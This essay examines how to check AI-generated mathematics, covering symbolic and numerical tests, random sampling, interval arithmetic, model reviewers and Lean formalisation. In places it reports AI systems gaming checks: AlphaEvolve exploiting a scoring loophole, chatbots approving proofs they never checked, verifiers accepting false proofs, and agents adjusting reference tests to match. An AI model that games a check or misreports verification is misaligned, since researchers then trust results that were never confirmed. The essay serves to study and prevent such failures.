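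A proof can rely on an assumption that never appears as a formula. One of Bui-Thanh's chatbots assumed that certain coefficients were symmetric while trying to prove that they were. The algebra in a circular proof may be correct, so symbolic checks can miss the assumption, just as they can miss the reset condition in the Boscia theorem.

### How much a large number of checks adds

The Boscia agent passed 2,387 symbolic checks, but Zimmer and colleagues do not say how many different identities these covered. A script that confirms a rule for every pair among 50 variables will report 1,225 passes, but if the formulas differ only in their variable names, it has checked one identity 1,225 times. It would be more informative to report which steps of the derivation the script covered and what kind of error would have made each check fail.

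Some tests would pass whatever the agent wrote. In the black-hole project, Maxwell's equations turned out to hold for any choice of the functions in that family of solutions. Dimitrov rightly treats this as a more general result. It also means that the Maxwell check could not have caught a mistake in the particular functions the agent entered. Another check, such as Einstein's equations, would have had to catch it.

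Checks that build on one another can also share an error. Padhi had a chain of five reductions, each checked against the one before. If the first had started from a wrong formula, the other four could still have been consistent with it. A twenty-line script then compared the end of the chain with five exact values obtained by other means and two more that had not been used to build it, and all seven matched. This comparison was stronger evidence than the earlier checks because it could have exposed a mistake anywhere in the chain.

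Padhi also ran negative controls, which are variants that ought to fail. One counting formula had two layers of corrections, and a control that omitted one layer gave wrong results in exactly the cases where that layer should matter. If the control had given correct results everywhere, the full formula's success would not have been evidence for the layer.

The software also needs testing. Before using a new tool on an open problem, Padhi tried it on a solved one, and found that one library's routine failed on the examples in its own documentation.

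Scripts can produce a false zero. One of Dimitrov's agents copied a long product from a notebook that had wrapped it over two lines. Mathematica read the lines as separate expressions and differentiated only the first, a constant, which gave zero. There was no error message, and the agent stored the zero as an equation of motion. The mistake surfaced minutes later, when a solver reported that the system of equations was degenerate. It was one of seven silent failures in three runs, and existing precautions caught the other six. A successful check also gives zero, so a script should confirm that the two expressions it compares are not both zero by accident.

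### Effects on accuracy

Symbolic tools can improve a model's answers when they catch errors early. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that picks out equations while a model is still writing. SymPy evaluates both sides of each equation, using sampled values for any variables, because simplification can be slow or fail. If the sides disagree, the program deletes everything after the faulty step, adds a note that the step is wrong, and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per question. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds or less.

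They tested three openly available models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each:

| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The gains came from answers in which the program found a faulty equation, while accuracy on the others barely changed. Even the best model got 32% of its answers wrong, partly because the program tests each equation on its own. If a model misreads the question and then calculates correctly, every equation passes. The program also has to guess which equations are meant as identities, and it skips those that look like definitions or conditions to be solved.

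Yin found no such benefit. An agent with a SymPy verifier solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while a language model on its own solved all 20 each time. The verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, and it caught some errors, such as a discriminant of 16m + 12 that should have been 8m − 4. But the agent first split each problem into parts, and when it split one wrongly, the verifier confirmed correct answers to the wrong questions. Because the language model alone had already solved all 20 problems, this test could not have shown an improvement. It does show that the steps an agent adds to make its work checkable can introduce more errors than the checks remove.

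## What numerical checks and counterexample searches show

Numerical checks can test claims that are hard to write as identities, such as inequalities, limits and counts of solutions. But they test a claim only in the cases a script tries, so the value of a pass depends on how the script chooses those cases. The script can try every case of a small instance, draw cases at random, or search for the case most likely to break the claim.

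### Trying every case

Exhaustive enumeration settles a claim for the instances it covers, as long as the script is correct. Those instances have to be small, because each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations to check.

Readers can easily overestimate what an enumeration covered. The Boscia script tried every whole-number point of each small test problem, but it can only have tried some objectives, because their coefficients can take infinitely many values. A verification record should state which parts of a problem a script checked completely and which it only sampled.

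Checking small cases gives no information about larger ones unless an argument links the two. Such an argument exists for the sum of squares 1² + … + n². The sum grows by n² at each step, so it must be a cubic polynomial in n, and the formula n(n+1)(2n+1)/6 is also a cubic. Two cubics that agree at four points are identical, so checking n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 proves the formula for every n. Without this argument, checking 1,000 values would prove only those 1,000 cases.

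Without a link of this kind, even an enormous enumeration can mislead. In 1919 George Pólya considered whether, for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 has three.) This is true for every n from 2 to 906,150,256. In 1958 C. Brian Haselgrove proved that a counterexample exists and estimated it at about 1.8 × 10^361. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest one, 906,150,257, in 1980. The failure there is also slight, since in the stretch of failures that starts at this number, the numbers with an even count of prime factors lead by at most 829 out of some 906 million. An agent that checked the first hundred million cases would have found no counterexample.

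### Drawing cases at random

When there are too many cases to enumerate, a script can sample them. Suppose the claim fails in a fraction q of cases. One random sample misses the error with probability 1 − q, so n independent samples all miss it with probability

(1 − q)^n.

The Boscia agent ran 487 enumeration checks. The same number of random samples would miss an error affecting 0.1% of cases with probability 0.999^487, or about 61%. Reducing that probability to 5% would take about 3,000 samples.

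The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate q when n samples produce no failures. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which means that if the true rate were higher than this limit, a run with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For 487 samples, the limit is about 0.6%.

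*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a trial records no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a trial does not show the drug to be harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The equivalent questions for a script are whether it would have detected a failure and how many independent cases it tested. A thousand points from one run of an algorithm are not independent, because each depends on the one before.

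The rule limits only how often a claim fails, but a theorem must hold in every case. For example, it is false that every square matrix has an inverse, but a script that fills 2×2 matrices with random decimals will almost never find a counterexample, because a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) lacks an inverse only if ad equals bc exactly. Yet of the 16 such matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1, ten have no inverse. Testing a mix of random decimals and small whole numbers is therefore much better than testing random decimals alone, even a billion of them.

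A sample drawn without repeats from a finite set is more informative the more of the set it covers. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents report no burglary with one where only 10% have answered. If exactly one of N mathematical cases is a counterexample, checking n different cases at random misses it with probability 1 − n/N, so a script that checks a random 99% of the cases still has a 1% chance of missing it.

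### Searching for the worst case

A directed search uses the result of each trial to choose the next, unlike random sampling. In the Berlin project on an electrical network, the agent first drew 1.4 million settings at random, and none had more than 120 real solutions. By the rule of three, this implies with 95% confidence that such settings make up less than about one in 470,000 of the distribution the script samples from.

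That limit may well be correct, but a directed search found a setting with 192 solutions. Zimmer and colleagues describe how the agent combined hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape a dead end. It also restarted from the best settings found so far. Nearby settings had 192 solutions too, so the random samples had missed a small region rather than a single point. Nobody knows whether 192 is the maximum.

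An agent can look for counterexamples in the same way. To test a claim that A ≤ B, it can search for inputs that make A − B as large as possible and stop when the difference becomes positive. If it finds no counterexample, the rule of three does not apply, because the trials are not independent random draws.

Random tests can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Halbey, Deza and colleagues studied the Frank–Wolfe algorithm on a disc with the optimum on its edge in *Lower Bounds for Frank-Wolfe on Strongly Convex Sets* (2026). Earlier theory guaranteed that the error after T steps falls at least as fast as 1/T², up to a constant. From every starting point they tried, the error fell more like 1/T⁴, so a better guarantee seemed possible.

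But the runs also showed long stretches of slow progress interrupted by sudden drops in the error, so the team searched for starting points that would delay the first drop. A grid of 10,000 starting values contained a few narrow peaks, and finer grids revealed longer slow stretches. The team then picked a point on the slow path very near the optimum and worked backward through the algorithm's steps to find where such a path begins. From that start, the error did fall like 1/T². The proof that the guarantee cannot be improved uses the same backward calculation.

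A directed search can exploit flaws in the test as well as in the claim. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models rewrite search programs and keeps those whose results score best. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on it in several. But it sometimes found loopholes, for example when the scoring program required a function to be positive everywhere but tested this only at separate points. The function −sin²(10πx), for instance, is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so it would pass a test for negative values at those points, but it reaches −1 halfway between them.

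Even a correct result from a search covers only the sizes the search tried. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to turn a pattern seen on a finite test set into a general statement and prove it.

An exact formula makes that step easier to check. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to find small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The points in this problem have three coordinates that are whole numbers modulo a prime p. For primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, the system found a set of size

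p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

Georgiev and colleagues compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, the formula and a hand count of the points both give 53. The count does not test whether the set contains a line in every direction, but for p = 5 there are only 31 directions to check. In four dimensions, the formula left a term of order p^1.5 unspecified, so there was no exact number to compare and the researchers had to check the proof by hand.

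### The Frank–Wolfe lower bound

The disc is the p = 2 case of a family of sets called ℓ_p balls. In the plane, an ℓ_p ball is the set of points with |x₁|^p + |x₂|^p ≤ 1, and it looks more like a square as p grows. After its first approach failed, the Berlin agent looked for the slowest possible run on these sets. *Curvature-Dependent Lower Bounds for Frank-Wolfe* (Halbey, Roux and Pokutta, published May 2026) gives the full theorem and proof.

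The test problem is to minimise the squared distance to the point (1, 0), which is itself in the ball. The agent wrote the current point as (1 − u, w) and derived exact formulas for one step of the algorithm. For p = 3, a step works as follows:

1. Compute M = (u^1.5 + |w|^1.5)^(2/3).
2. Find the target point v. Its first coordinate is √(u/M). Its second is √(|w|/M), with the opposite sign to w.
3. Move a fraction λ of the way to v, where λ is M − u + u² + w² divided by the squared distance to v. This is the fraction that lowers the objective most.

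The curve onto which the agent's simulated points settled, with w changing sign at each step, is

|w| ≈ C·u^(2 − 1/p).

Here C = (p/(p+1))^((p−1)/p), which is about 0.825 for p = 3. The agent ran more than thirty numerical checks using BigFloat, a Julia number type that can hold hundreds of digits.

One step can be checked with a pocket calculator. (This calculation and the others in this subsection are original.) For a starting point near the curve for p = 3, with u = 0.01 and w = 0.000384, M is about 0.01005, v is about (0.9975, −0.1955) and λ is about 0.0039. The step leads to u = 0.00997 and w = −0.000382, which is again near the curve, with the sign of w reversed. The distance r to the optimum shrinks by 0.294%, which matches the value from the formula in the proof, about 1.363·r^(4/3).

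Adding up such small improvements gives the theorem. For every p ≥ 3 there is a starting point from which the error after T steps approaches

((p+1)/p)² · (p/(4(p−1)))^(p/(p−1)) · T^(−p/(p−1)).

For p = 3 this is about 0.408·T^(−3/2), and the exact constant is 1/√6. The power of T matches the known guarantee, so nobody can improve that guarantee by more than a constant factor for these values of p. The theorem assumes that each step has the best possible length, which in this problem is equivalent to following a standard "short step" rule.

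A reader can test the constant by simulating the algorithm and multiplying the error by T^1.5, but this product approaches 0.408 slowly. Starting from the point above, it should be about 0.29 after 1,000 steps, 0.39 after 10,000 and 0.407 after 100,000. An agent that stopped at 1,000 steps might reject a correct theorem. A quicker test is to raise the error to the power −2/3, which should give a value that grows by about 1.817 per step. In the single step calculated above, it grows by 1.823. Zimmer and colleagues report that the agent's constants agreed with its simulations to within 0.2%.

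The proof depends on whether a point that strays slightly from the curve comes back. Near the optimum, each step multiplies the deviation, in suitably scaled coordinates, by about −2/(p − 1). The proof uses this formula for p ≥ 3, but the algebra behind it also works for smaller p:

| p | Error falls like | Constant | Factor for a small deviation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−2) | – | −2 | proved separately |
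| 2.5 | T^(−5/3) | – | −1.33 | open |
| 3 | T^(−3/2) | 0.408 | −1 | proved |
| 4 | T^(−4/3) | 0.361 | −0.67 | proved |
| 6 | T^(−6/5) | 0.321 | −0.40 | proved |

Above p = 3, deviations from the curve die out, so an approximate starting point is good enough. At p = 3 they barely shrink, and the proof needs a more precise estimate to show this. Below p = 3 they grow, so a run that starts slightly off the curve moves farther from it. This growth also fits the agent's observation that w no longer changes sign at every step.

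Simulations for p between 2 and 3 nevertheless suggested the same rate. With enough digits, a computer can keep any finite run close to the curve, but the existing proof requires the run to stay close forever. At p = 2, the agent's formula for the shrinkage per step gives (4/3)r, matching the value that the team studying the disc found by a different method. This agreement makes it likely that the rate also holds between 2 and 3. But the proof for p ≥ 3 relies on deviations not growing, and the proof for the disc relies on being able to run the algorithm backward almost uniquely. Nobody has yet adapted either proof to values between 2 and 3.

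The researchers gave the agent the earlier bounds and asked for a matching one. After the agent completed a draft, they proofread the proof, improved the presentation and fixed minor issues, which they do not list. The proofreading mattered because thirty numerical checks of formulas cannot confirm an argument about infinitely many steps.

They also derived one extension by hand, replacing the squared distance with higher powers of the distance. The algorithm still visits the same points, so the new error is a power of the old one. But the bound no longer matches the known guarantee. For p = 3 and the fourth power, the error on this example falls like T^(−3), while the guarantee is T^(−1.2).

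### Agreement to ten digits

A false formula can pass a numerical check if its error is smaller than the check's tolerance. The Borwein integrals, which David and Jonathan Borwein published in 2001, are an example. They use the function sinc(x) = sin(x)/x, with sinc(0) = 1. *An approach to Borwein integrals* (2024) explains that the integral of sinc(x) over the whole number line is π, and that it remains π when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13). When sinc(x/15) is included, the integral is about 5 × 10^(−11) less than π, so a script that accepts differences below 10^(−10) would wrongly report that it still equals π.

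*Properties of associated Legendre conical functions* (2025) explains the break. The pattern holds as long as 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … is at most 1. The sum is 0.955 up to 1/13, and adding 1/15 raises it to 1.022. One can picture a block whose flat top extends from −1 to 1. The first extra factor blurs the block over a distance of 1/3 to each side, the next over 1/5, and so on. The integral depends only on the height at the centre, which stays the same until the combined blur reaches it from the edges.

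A longer run of successes would not have been safe to rely on either. Jia, Tang and Kempf (2016) show in *Integration by differentiation* how to build similar sequences in which any chosen number of terms equal π before the pattern fails. Agreement to many digits is also no guarantee, since Baillie (2011) mentions in *Fun With Very Large Numbers* a false formula by Jonathan and Peter Borwein that is correct to over 42 billion decimal places.

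The numbers 3, 5, 7 and so on were a special choice, and a different choice can break the pattern with only three factors. *Sinc integrals and tiny numbers* (2015) gives the integral of sinc(x)·sinc(x)·sinc(x/3) from 0 to infinity as 11π/24, but it would be 12π/24 if the pattern held for all such products. An agent that varied the numbers instead of extending the sequence would have seen this 8% discrepancy.

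### Rounding error and tolerances

Rounding can make a script report an error in a correct identity. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and subtracting two nearly equal numbers can wipe out most of them. For example, (1 − cos x)/x² is equivalent to 2·sin²(x/2)/x², and both are very close to 0.5 at x = 10^(−8). But a standard program rounds cos x to exactly 1, so it returns 0 for the first formula. It returns 0.5 for the second, which avoids the subtraction.

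Rounding errors can also grow over a calculation. On the disc, the deviation formula has a factor of −2, so an error doubles in size with each step. After 1,000 steps it has grown by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. This fits the finding by Halbey, Deza and colleagues that a slow path of 1,000 steps requires an accuracy of about 10^(−300). They used BigFloat numbers with 1,000 binary digits. With ordinary 16-digit numbers, a simulation would leave the slow path after roughly 50 steps and start to converge faster. An agent might then conclude that it had refuted a correct lower bound.

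A script has to accept small differences because of rounding, and the size of this tolerance determines which mistakes it can catch. In the example for p = 3, the error after 100,000 steps is about 1.3 × 10^(−8), so a script that accepts any difference below 10^(−6) will also accept a constant ten times too large. A tolerance relative to the expected value is better here. A limit of 0.2% would catch a missing factor of two, but not a constant that differs from 1/√6 by only 0.1%.

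Repeating a calculation with more digits helps distinguish rounding error from a real discrepancy. Rounding error shrinks as the number of digits grows, whereas the shortfall in the Borwein integral stays at about 5 × 10^(−11). When estimating a limit as T grows, the script should also increase T, because extra digits don't reduce the error from stopping too early.

Interval arithmetic gives a guaranteed margin of error, which extra digits alone do not. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and always rounds outward, so the true result must lie between them. It can also cover all the points in a range at once. Suppose an agent claims that x² − 2x + 1.1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1. Between 0.95 and 1, x² lies between 0.9025 and 1, and 2x lies between 1.9 and 2, so the expression is at least 0.9025 − 2 + 1.1 = 0.0025. Splitting the range into twenty equal pieces and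 bounding the expression on each one this way proves the claim, including for the points that a grid would skip. The method also would not wrongly confirm that −sin²(10πx) is never negative, as a grid with a spacing of 0.1 would.

The limits are often too wide to be useful. If the script treats the range from 0 to 1 as one piece, it can show only that the expression lies between −0.9 and 2.1. Smaller pieces give narrower limits, but the number needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Interval arithmetic also usually cannot prove that two numbers are equal. It could prove that the Borwein integral with sinc(x/15) is not π by showing that it lies strictly below π, but for the earlier integrals it could show only that any difference from π is tiny.

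### Tests that copy the formula

A numerical check can't detect an error in a formula if the script uses that same formula to compute the "correct" answer. Suppose an agent makes an error in the formula for the target point v in the Frank–Wolfe project, then compares the formula with a simulation that calls it. The results will agree to every digit despite the error.

An independent test would start from the definition of the algorithm. The target is the point of the ball where a certain linear function is smallest, so the script can try many points around the edge and pick the one with the lowest value. In the calculation above, that point should be near (0.9975, −0.1955). The script can then try many step lengths, and should find that moving about 0.39% of the way to the target lowers the objective most. This method is slow and not very precise, but it would reveal an error in the algebra.

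An agent may run its code once, save the output and use it as the expected answer. Such a test can detect later changes to the code, but not a mistake that was there from the start. An agent may also respond to a mismatch by changing the reference calculation until the two agree. A researcher can look for both problems by checking where the expected values come from, which usually takes less time than reading the derivation. The researcher can also put a deliberate error into the formula, such as an extra factor of two, and confirm that the test fails.

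The Berlin agent estimated the constants from simulations before it had formulas for them, so it could not have copied the estimates from the formulas. But it then knew which numbers the derivation had to produce, and it could have adjusted a faulty argument to match. Testing the finished formulas at values of p not used for the estimates would guard against this.

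## Review by other models and by proof assistants

A second checker is useful only for errors that the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors in a set of derivations. If they miss errors independently, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors escape both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first missed, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% escape, three times as many. In both cases, each checker's individual catch rate is 80%.

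The 12% could arise if there were about 11% of errors that neither checker could detect, and each checker missed a tenth of the rest. A third checker of the same kind, that also could not detect those errors, would then lower the share that escapes only to 11.2%. A different kind of checker that missed 20% of the errors that escaped the first two would lower it to 2.4%.

### One misunderstanding in two places

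A test is least independent when the model that wrote the derivation also writes the test. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number of votes that is at least half of n, and the model reads this as "more than half". For n = 4, its formula gives 3, but the right answer is 2. If the model then writes a brute-force test, it will probably program the same reading and get 3 again. Trying more values of n won't reveal the misreading, though the test can still catch an algebra mistake because it counts votes one by one instead of using the formula.

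A fresh session with the same model may help as a reviewer if it gets the original question rather than the agent's restatement, which would pass on any misreading. A model from another company probably shares fewer of the agent's blind spots, but it may still share some. When Bui-Thanh asked Claude and ChatGPT to prove the same basic fact about interpolating polynomials, their proofs differed slightly but used the same notation, which he took as a possible sign of similar training data.

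### Chatbots that report a check

Bui-Thanh's February 2026 case study is about estimating the error of a method for numerical integration. His students had proved one formula by hand, and he asked a chatbot to check their proof. The chatbot called it "rigorous and correct" but gave no sign that it had worked through any step. This made him suspicious, so he asked for the algebra line by line. The second reply was detailed enough to speed up his own review.

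The proof was correct, so the first reply was right. But a chatbot that approves everything would have given the same reply, and would also have approved a faulty proof.

The students had guessed a general formula for integrating by parts n times. The chatbot tested it at n = 3 and found that it failed, but the replacement it offered left out necessary factorials. When Bui-Thanh asked the chatbot to verify the replacement, it wrongly said the formula was correct. The other chatbot, given the same question, produced the correct formula.

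Known values turned out to be a more reliable check than a request to verify. The method has several free parameters, and the students had worked out their values for n = 2 and n = 3. For an interval from a to b, the chatbot's general formula for one parameter was

−(b − a)²/(8(2n − 1)).

At n = 2 this gives −(b − a)²/24, which matches the students' result. For the next parameter, the chatbot gave a formula without making this comparison. When Bui-Thanh asked for the comparison, the formula failed. He went through the derivation, suspected an earlier coefficient and had the chatbot recalculate, which gave the right answer.

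Some systems make model review a fixed stage. *ReasFlow* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for applied mathematics that audits its own derivations before a researcher sees them. The audit checks the logic, the calculations and each step that replaces a quantity with a larger or smaller one. It also looks for hidden assumptions and unnecessarily loose bounds. The aim is to remove basic errors so that the expert can concentrate on the ideas.

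ReasFlow wrote five complete papers from short prompts, and these got the highest overall scores in a comparison with other research agents. But a language model assigned the scores using a rubric, and it could have missed the same errors as the audit, so a high score is weak evidence that the proofs are correct. Gemini 3 Pro consistently gave perfect scores, which can't distinguish a paper with one subtle error from a paper with none. To measure the audit's effect directly, experts could count the errors in papers written with and without it.

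### Three verifiers that could not agree

When several models must agree, the rule for combining their verdicts can fail too. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) records everything such a system did while it worked on an open problem. The data are 51,754 traced observations from three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

Alice sends Bob a message in bits, and Bob can send bits back. An adversary can erase some of the bits sent in either direction. The problem is to find what fraction of all the bits the adversary can erase before Bob can no longer recover the message. Earlier work had shown that this threshold lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

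One model, the prover, wrote proof attempts. A coordinator picked out those the prover presented as complete and sent them to three verifiers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three had to approve. If a verifier crashed or returned output the software could not read, the system recorded its verdict as "not approved".

Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none passed. In ten cases the Claude verifier returned no verdict, eight times because the software could not extract an answer from its output and twice because the connection to the model failed. Approval had to be unanimous, so those ten attempts would have failed even if they had been correct. The system displayed no error, and its records did not distinguish a technical failure from a mathematical objection.

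Counting a crash as a "no" keeps an unchecked proof from being accepted, and requiring unanimity guards against one lenient verifier, but together these rules made a panel that could almost never approve a proof. Xu and colleagues suggest recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator when a verdict is missing. The system could then rerun the missing review.

In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. All three attempts claimed that the threshold is exactly 2/3, and Gemini's reviews described them as rigorous. A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. A majority vote would have been enough to prevent this, without requiring unanimity.

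The splits are weaker evidence for the value of three verifiers than they first seem. All three verifiers worked in only two of the twelve cases, so at least one split was between only two models. No expert judged the three attempts either. The GPT verifier rejected all twelve, as would a program that always answered "no". A fair test would also include correct proofs, to check whether a verifier can recognise one.

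It is also unclear whether the benefit came from using a different model. Ten of the twelve attempts came from the run with Gemini as the prover, so Gemini was grading its own work in at least one of the three approvals. Xu and colleagues point out that a second review by the same model might also have caught the problem, but they didn't test this.

### How a correction became a lemma

The system also kept a library of lemmas, or small proved results, for later attempts to reuse. A separate model extracted them from proof attempts and the verifiers' reviews. It was told to take only statements that were both stated and proved in the text, without repairing or extending them.

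Of the 93 lemmas added during the three runs, 24 came from reviews that had rejected an attempt or recorded a crash. In one such review, a verifier had pointed out that solving p = 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. The arithmetic is correct, but the equation came from the faulty proof, and the lemma omitted this. A later prover that retrieved the lemma could mistake 4/9 for an established fact about the problem.

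Other stored lemmas were true but useless, such as one stating that p is greater than 3/5 when p lies between 3/5 and 4/5. They take up space in search results and make the library look more useful than it is.

These lemmas reached the provers. Of the library's 1,469 answers, 174 cited at least one lemma taken from a review, and 168 of those went to the GPT run. That run never sent an attempt to the verifiers, so the review lemmas it retrieved were fragments of arguments about other runs' failed proofs. It is unknown whether this did any harm. The 69 lemmas from proof attempts had not passed verification either, but they at least kept their original role as steps in an argument.

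The extractor handled bad proofs much better than it handled criticism. Eight attempts in the library were written under a test instruction to invent an argument and claim success. The extractor took an average of 0.25 lemmas from each, compared with 3.82 from each genuine attempt. One simple remedy is to stop extracting lemmas from reviews. Another is to keep extracting them but store each with a label such as "found while refuting attempt 7", and show the label whenever a prover retrieves the lemma.

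### What a Lean proof guarantees

A proof assistant avoids the problem of models judging models because its small trusted core, the kernel, checks proofs by fixed rules. If Lean's kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

A Lean proof can compile and still be incomplete, because Lean lets an author leave gaps. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it then compiles with only a warning. An author can also declare new axioms, which could assume the result to be proved. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* adds a third thing to check for, the tactic `native_decide`, which hands part of the checking to the compiler, so a reader has to trust much more code. A script can check for all three in seconds. The ten main files in the OpenAI release that noze examined contain none of them and rely only on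 Lean's three standard axioms.

It is harder to check that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the informal claim. Small differences in convention can change the meaning of a formula. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a paper may mean something else if a subtraction would go below zero.

Lean would catch the error in the Boscia theorem, but it might not stop the paper from overstating the result. The theorem's summary states the inequality for every polytope, but it does not hold for all of them. A formal proof would fail at the step from R to γ, because it would have to show that the reset point lies in X, and this cannot be proved. The agent might then assume that X is a box, which makes the theorem true and lets Lean accept the proof. If the paper still said "every polytope", a reader who saw "verified in Lean" could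 believe a false claim.

A formal proof may also leave the hardest part of the subject unchecked. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), on the equations of fluid flow, has a Lean proof for each of its implications, but it states that the Lean library contains no fluid equations. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and the paper assumes the facts that connect these to fluids. Because it says so, readers know which part they still have to check.

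Faithfulness is easier to check when the statement is short. According to Liu, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 came out as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines with a brief explanatory note. Nobody can read that much code, but a mathematician can tell what it proves by reading only the final statement and the definitions it uses.

Some mathematicians want more than formal verification. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He would say he knows a result only after studying it and convincing himself. His objection is about understanding and does not cast doubt on Lean's kernel.

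### Testing the formal statement

Researchers usually check faithfulness by asking a language model whether the formal and informal statements match, which brings back the problem of shared blind spots. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) add two mechanical checks, which they developed while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a large reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean.

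Their semantic check uses one language model to compare the Lean statement directly with the original. A second model translates the Lean code back into English without seeing the comments or the source, and a judge compares this translation with the original. Hiding the comments matters because they often describe what the code was supposed to mean.

The numerical check turns the Lean statement into a Python calculation, picks points that meet its conditions and compares the two sides. This can reveal a wrong sign or a missing factor regardless of how the models assessed the wording. It can't handle most limits or infinite sums. It also can't detect when a true statement covers too few cases, because the two sides will agree at every point it tries.

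The vacuity check looks for theorems whose assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. For example, "If x is below 0 and above 1, then x = 50" is a valid theorem, but only because no x meets both conditions. To detect this, the program replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If Lean still accepts the proof, then the proof didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions are contradictory.

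One statement from the library shows why this check is useful. It describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), a function used in optics, in the quarter of the complex plane where both coordinates are positive. The source lists these zeros in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed a list of all of them in order of their first coordinate, starting with the smallest.

No such list exists, because no zero has the smallest first coordinate. Far from the origin, the zeros approach the horizontal axis. The function is symmetric under swapping the two coordinates, so other zeros come arbitrarily close to the vertical axis. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and the theorem was vacuously true. Only the vacuity check flagged the statement. The semantic check and every other method in the comparison accepted it, and Lean accepted the proof.

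In another case the translation was faithful, but the source was wrong. The source, a statement in a set of graduate-level problems, claimed that for a certain class of functions f there is a constant C with

|1 − (the terms of f's Taylor series up to zᵐ, divided by f(0))| ≤ C|z|^(m+1)

for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. The numerical check tried f(z) = e^z. For m = 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, so C would have to be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches 0. All the language models had accepted the statement, presumably because they were comparing two texts that did agree.

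Mei and Douglas then compared their combined checks with other methods on three sets of statements labeled correct or incorrect. In each cell below, the first number is the share of accepted statements that were incorrect, and the second is the share of correct statements that the method flagged.

| Method | Function library | Beyond Compilation (graduate level) | ProofNet (undergraduate level) |
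|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checks | 4.8% / 45.1% | 1.9% / 38.4% | 9.2% / 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 15.7% / 17.6% | 4.4% / 11.4% | 14.8% / 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 31.0% / 12.1% | 9.2% / 3.3% | 21.4% / 0.6% |
| LeanScorer (scores each part of a statement) | 10.8% / 54.4% | 4.0% / 31.4% | 12.6% / 27.6% |

The combined checks let through the fewest errors on all three sets. Part of this advantage comes from strictness, because any method can accept fewer wrong statements by flagging more statements overall. But strictness doesn't explain the advantage over LeanScorer on the function library and ProofNet, where the combined checks flagged fewer correct statements and still let through fewer errors. The function library favors the combined checks, however, because many of its wrong statements imitate mistakes from the project in which Mei and Douglas developed the checks.

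In Beyond Compilation, the numerical check flagged 41 statements labeled "correct", and expert review found a defect in every one. On a set of research-level statements, 8 of the check's 12 flags were right, and the other four came from errors in connecting Lean's functions to the Python ones.

A statement in the library can have a complete Lean proof without having been shown to match its source. Mei and Douglas count 1,142 statements with complete Lean proofs but only 641 that have passed the checks for faithfulness, so at least 501 of the proved statements may not yet match the source.

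### The Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the final statement is faithful, the formal proof may follow a different route from the paper's. This is the issue in a dispute over OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the agents had a proof after 88 hours, and that a second model took another 17 hours to formalise it.

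Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found places where they differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their objection concerns the lemmas and arguments used to reach it, and they say explicitly that they are not claiming the written proof is wrong. Liu, however, describes the disagreement as one about whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

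They begin with a small example of their own. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

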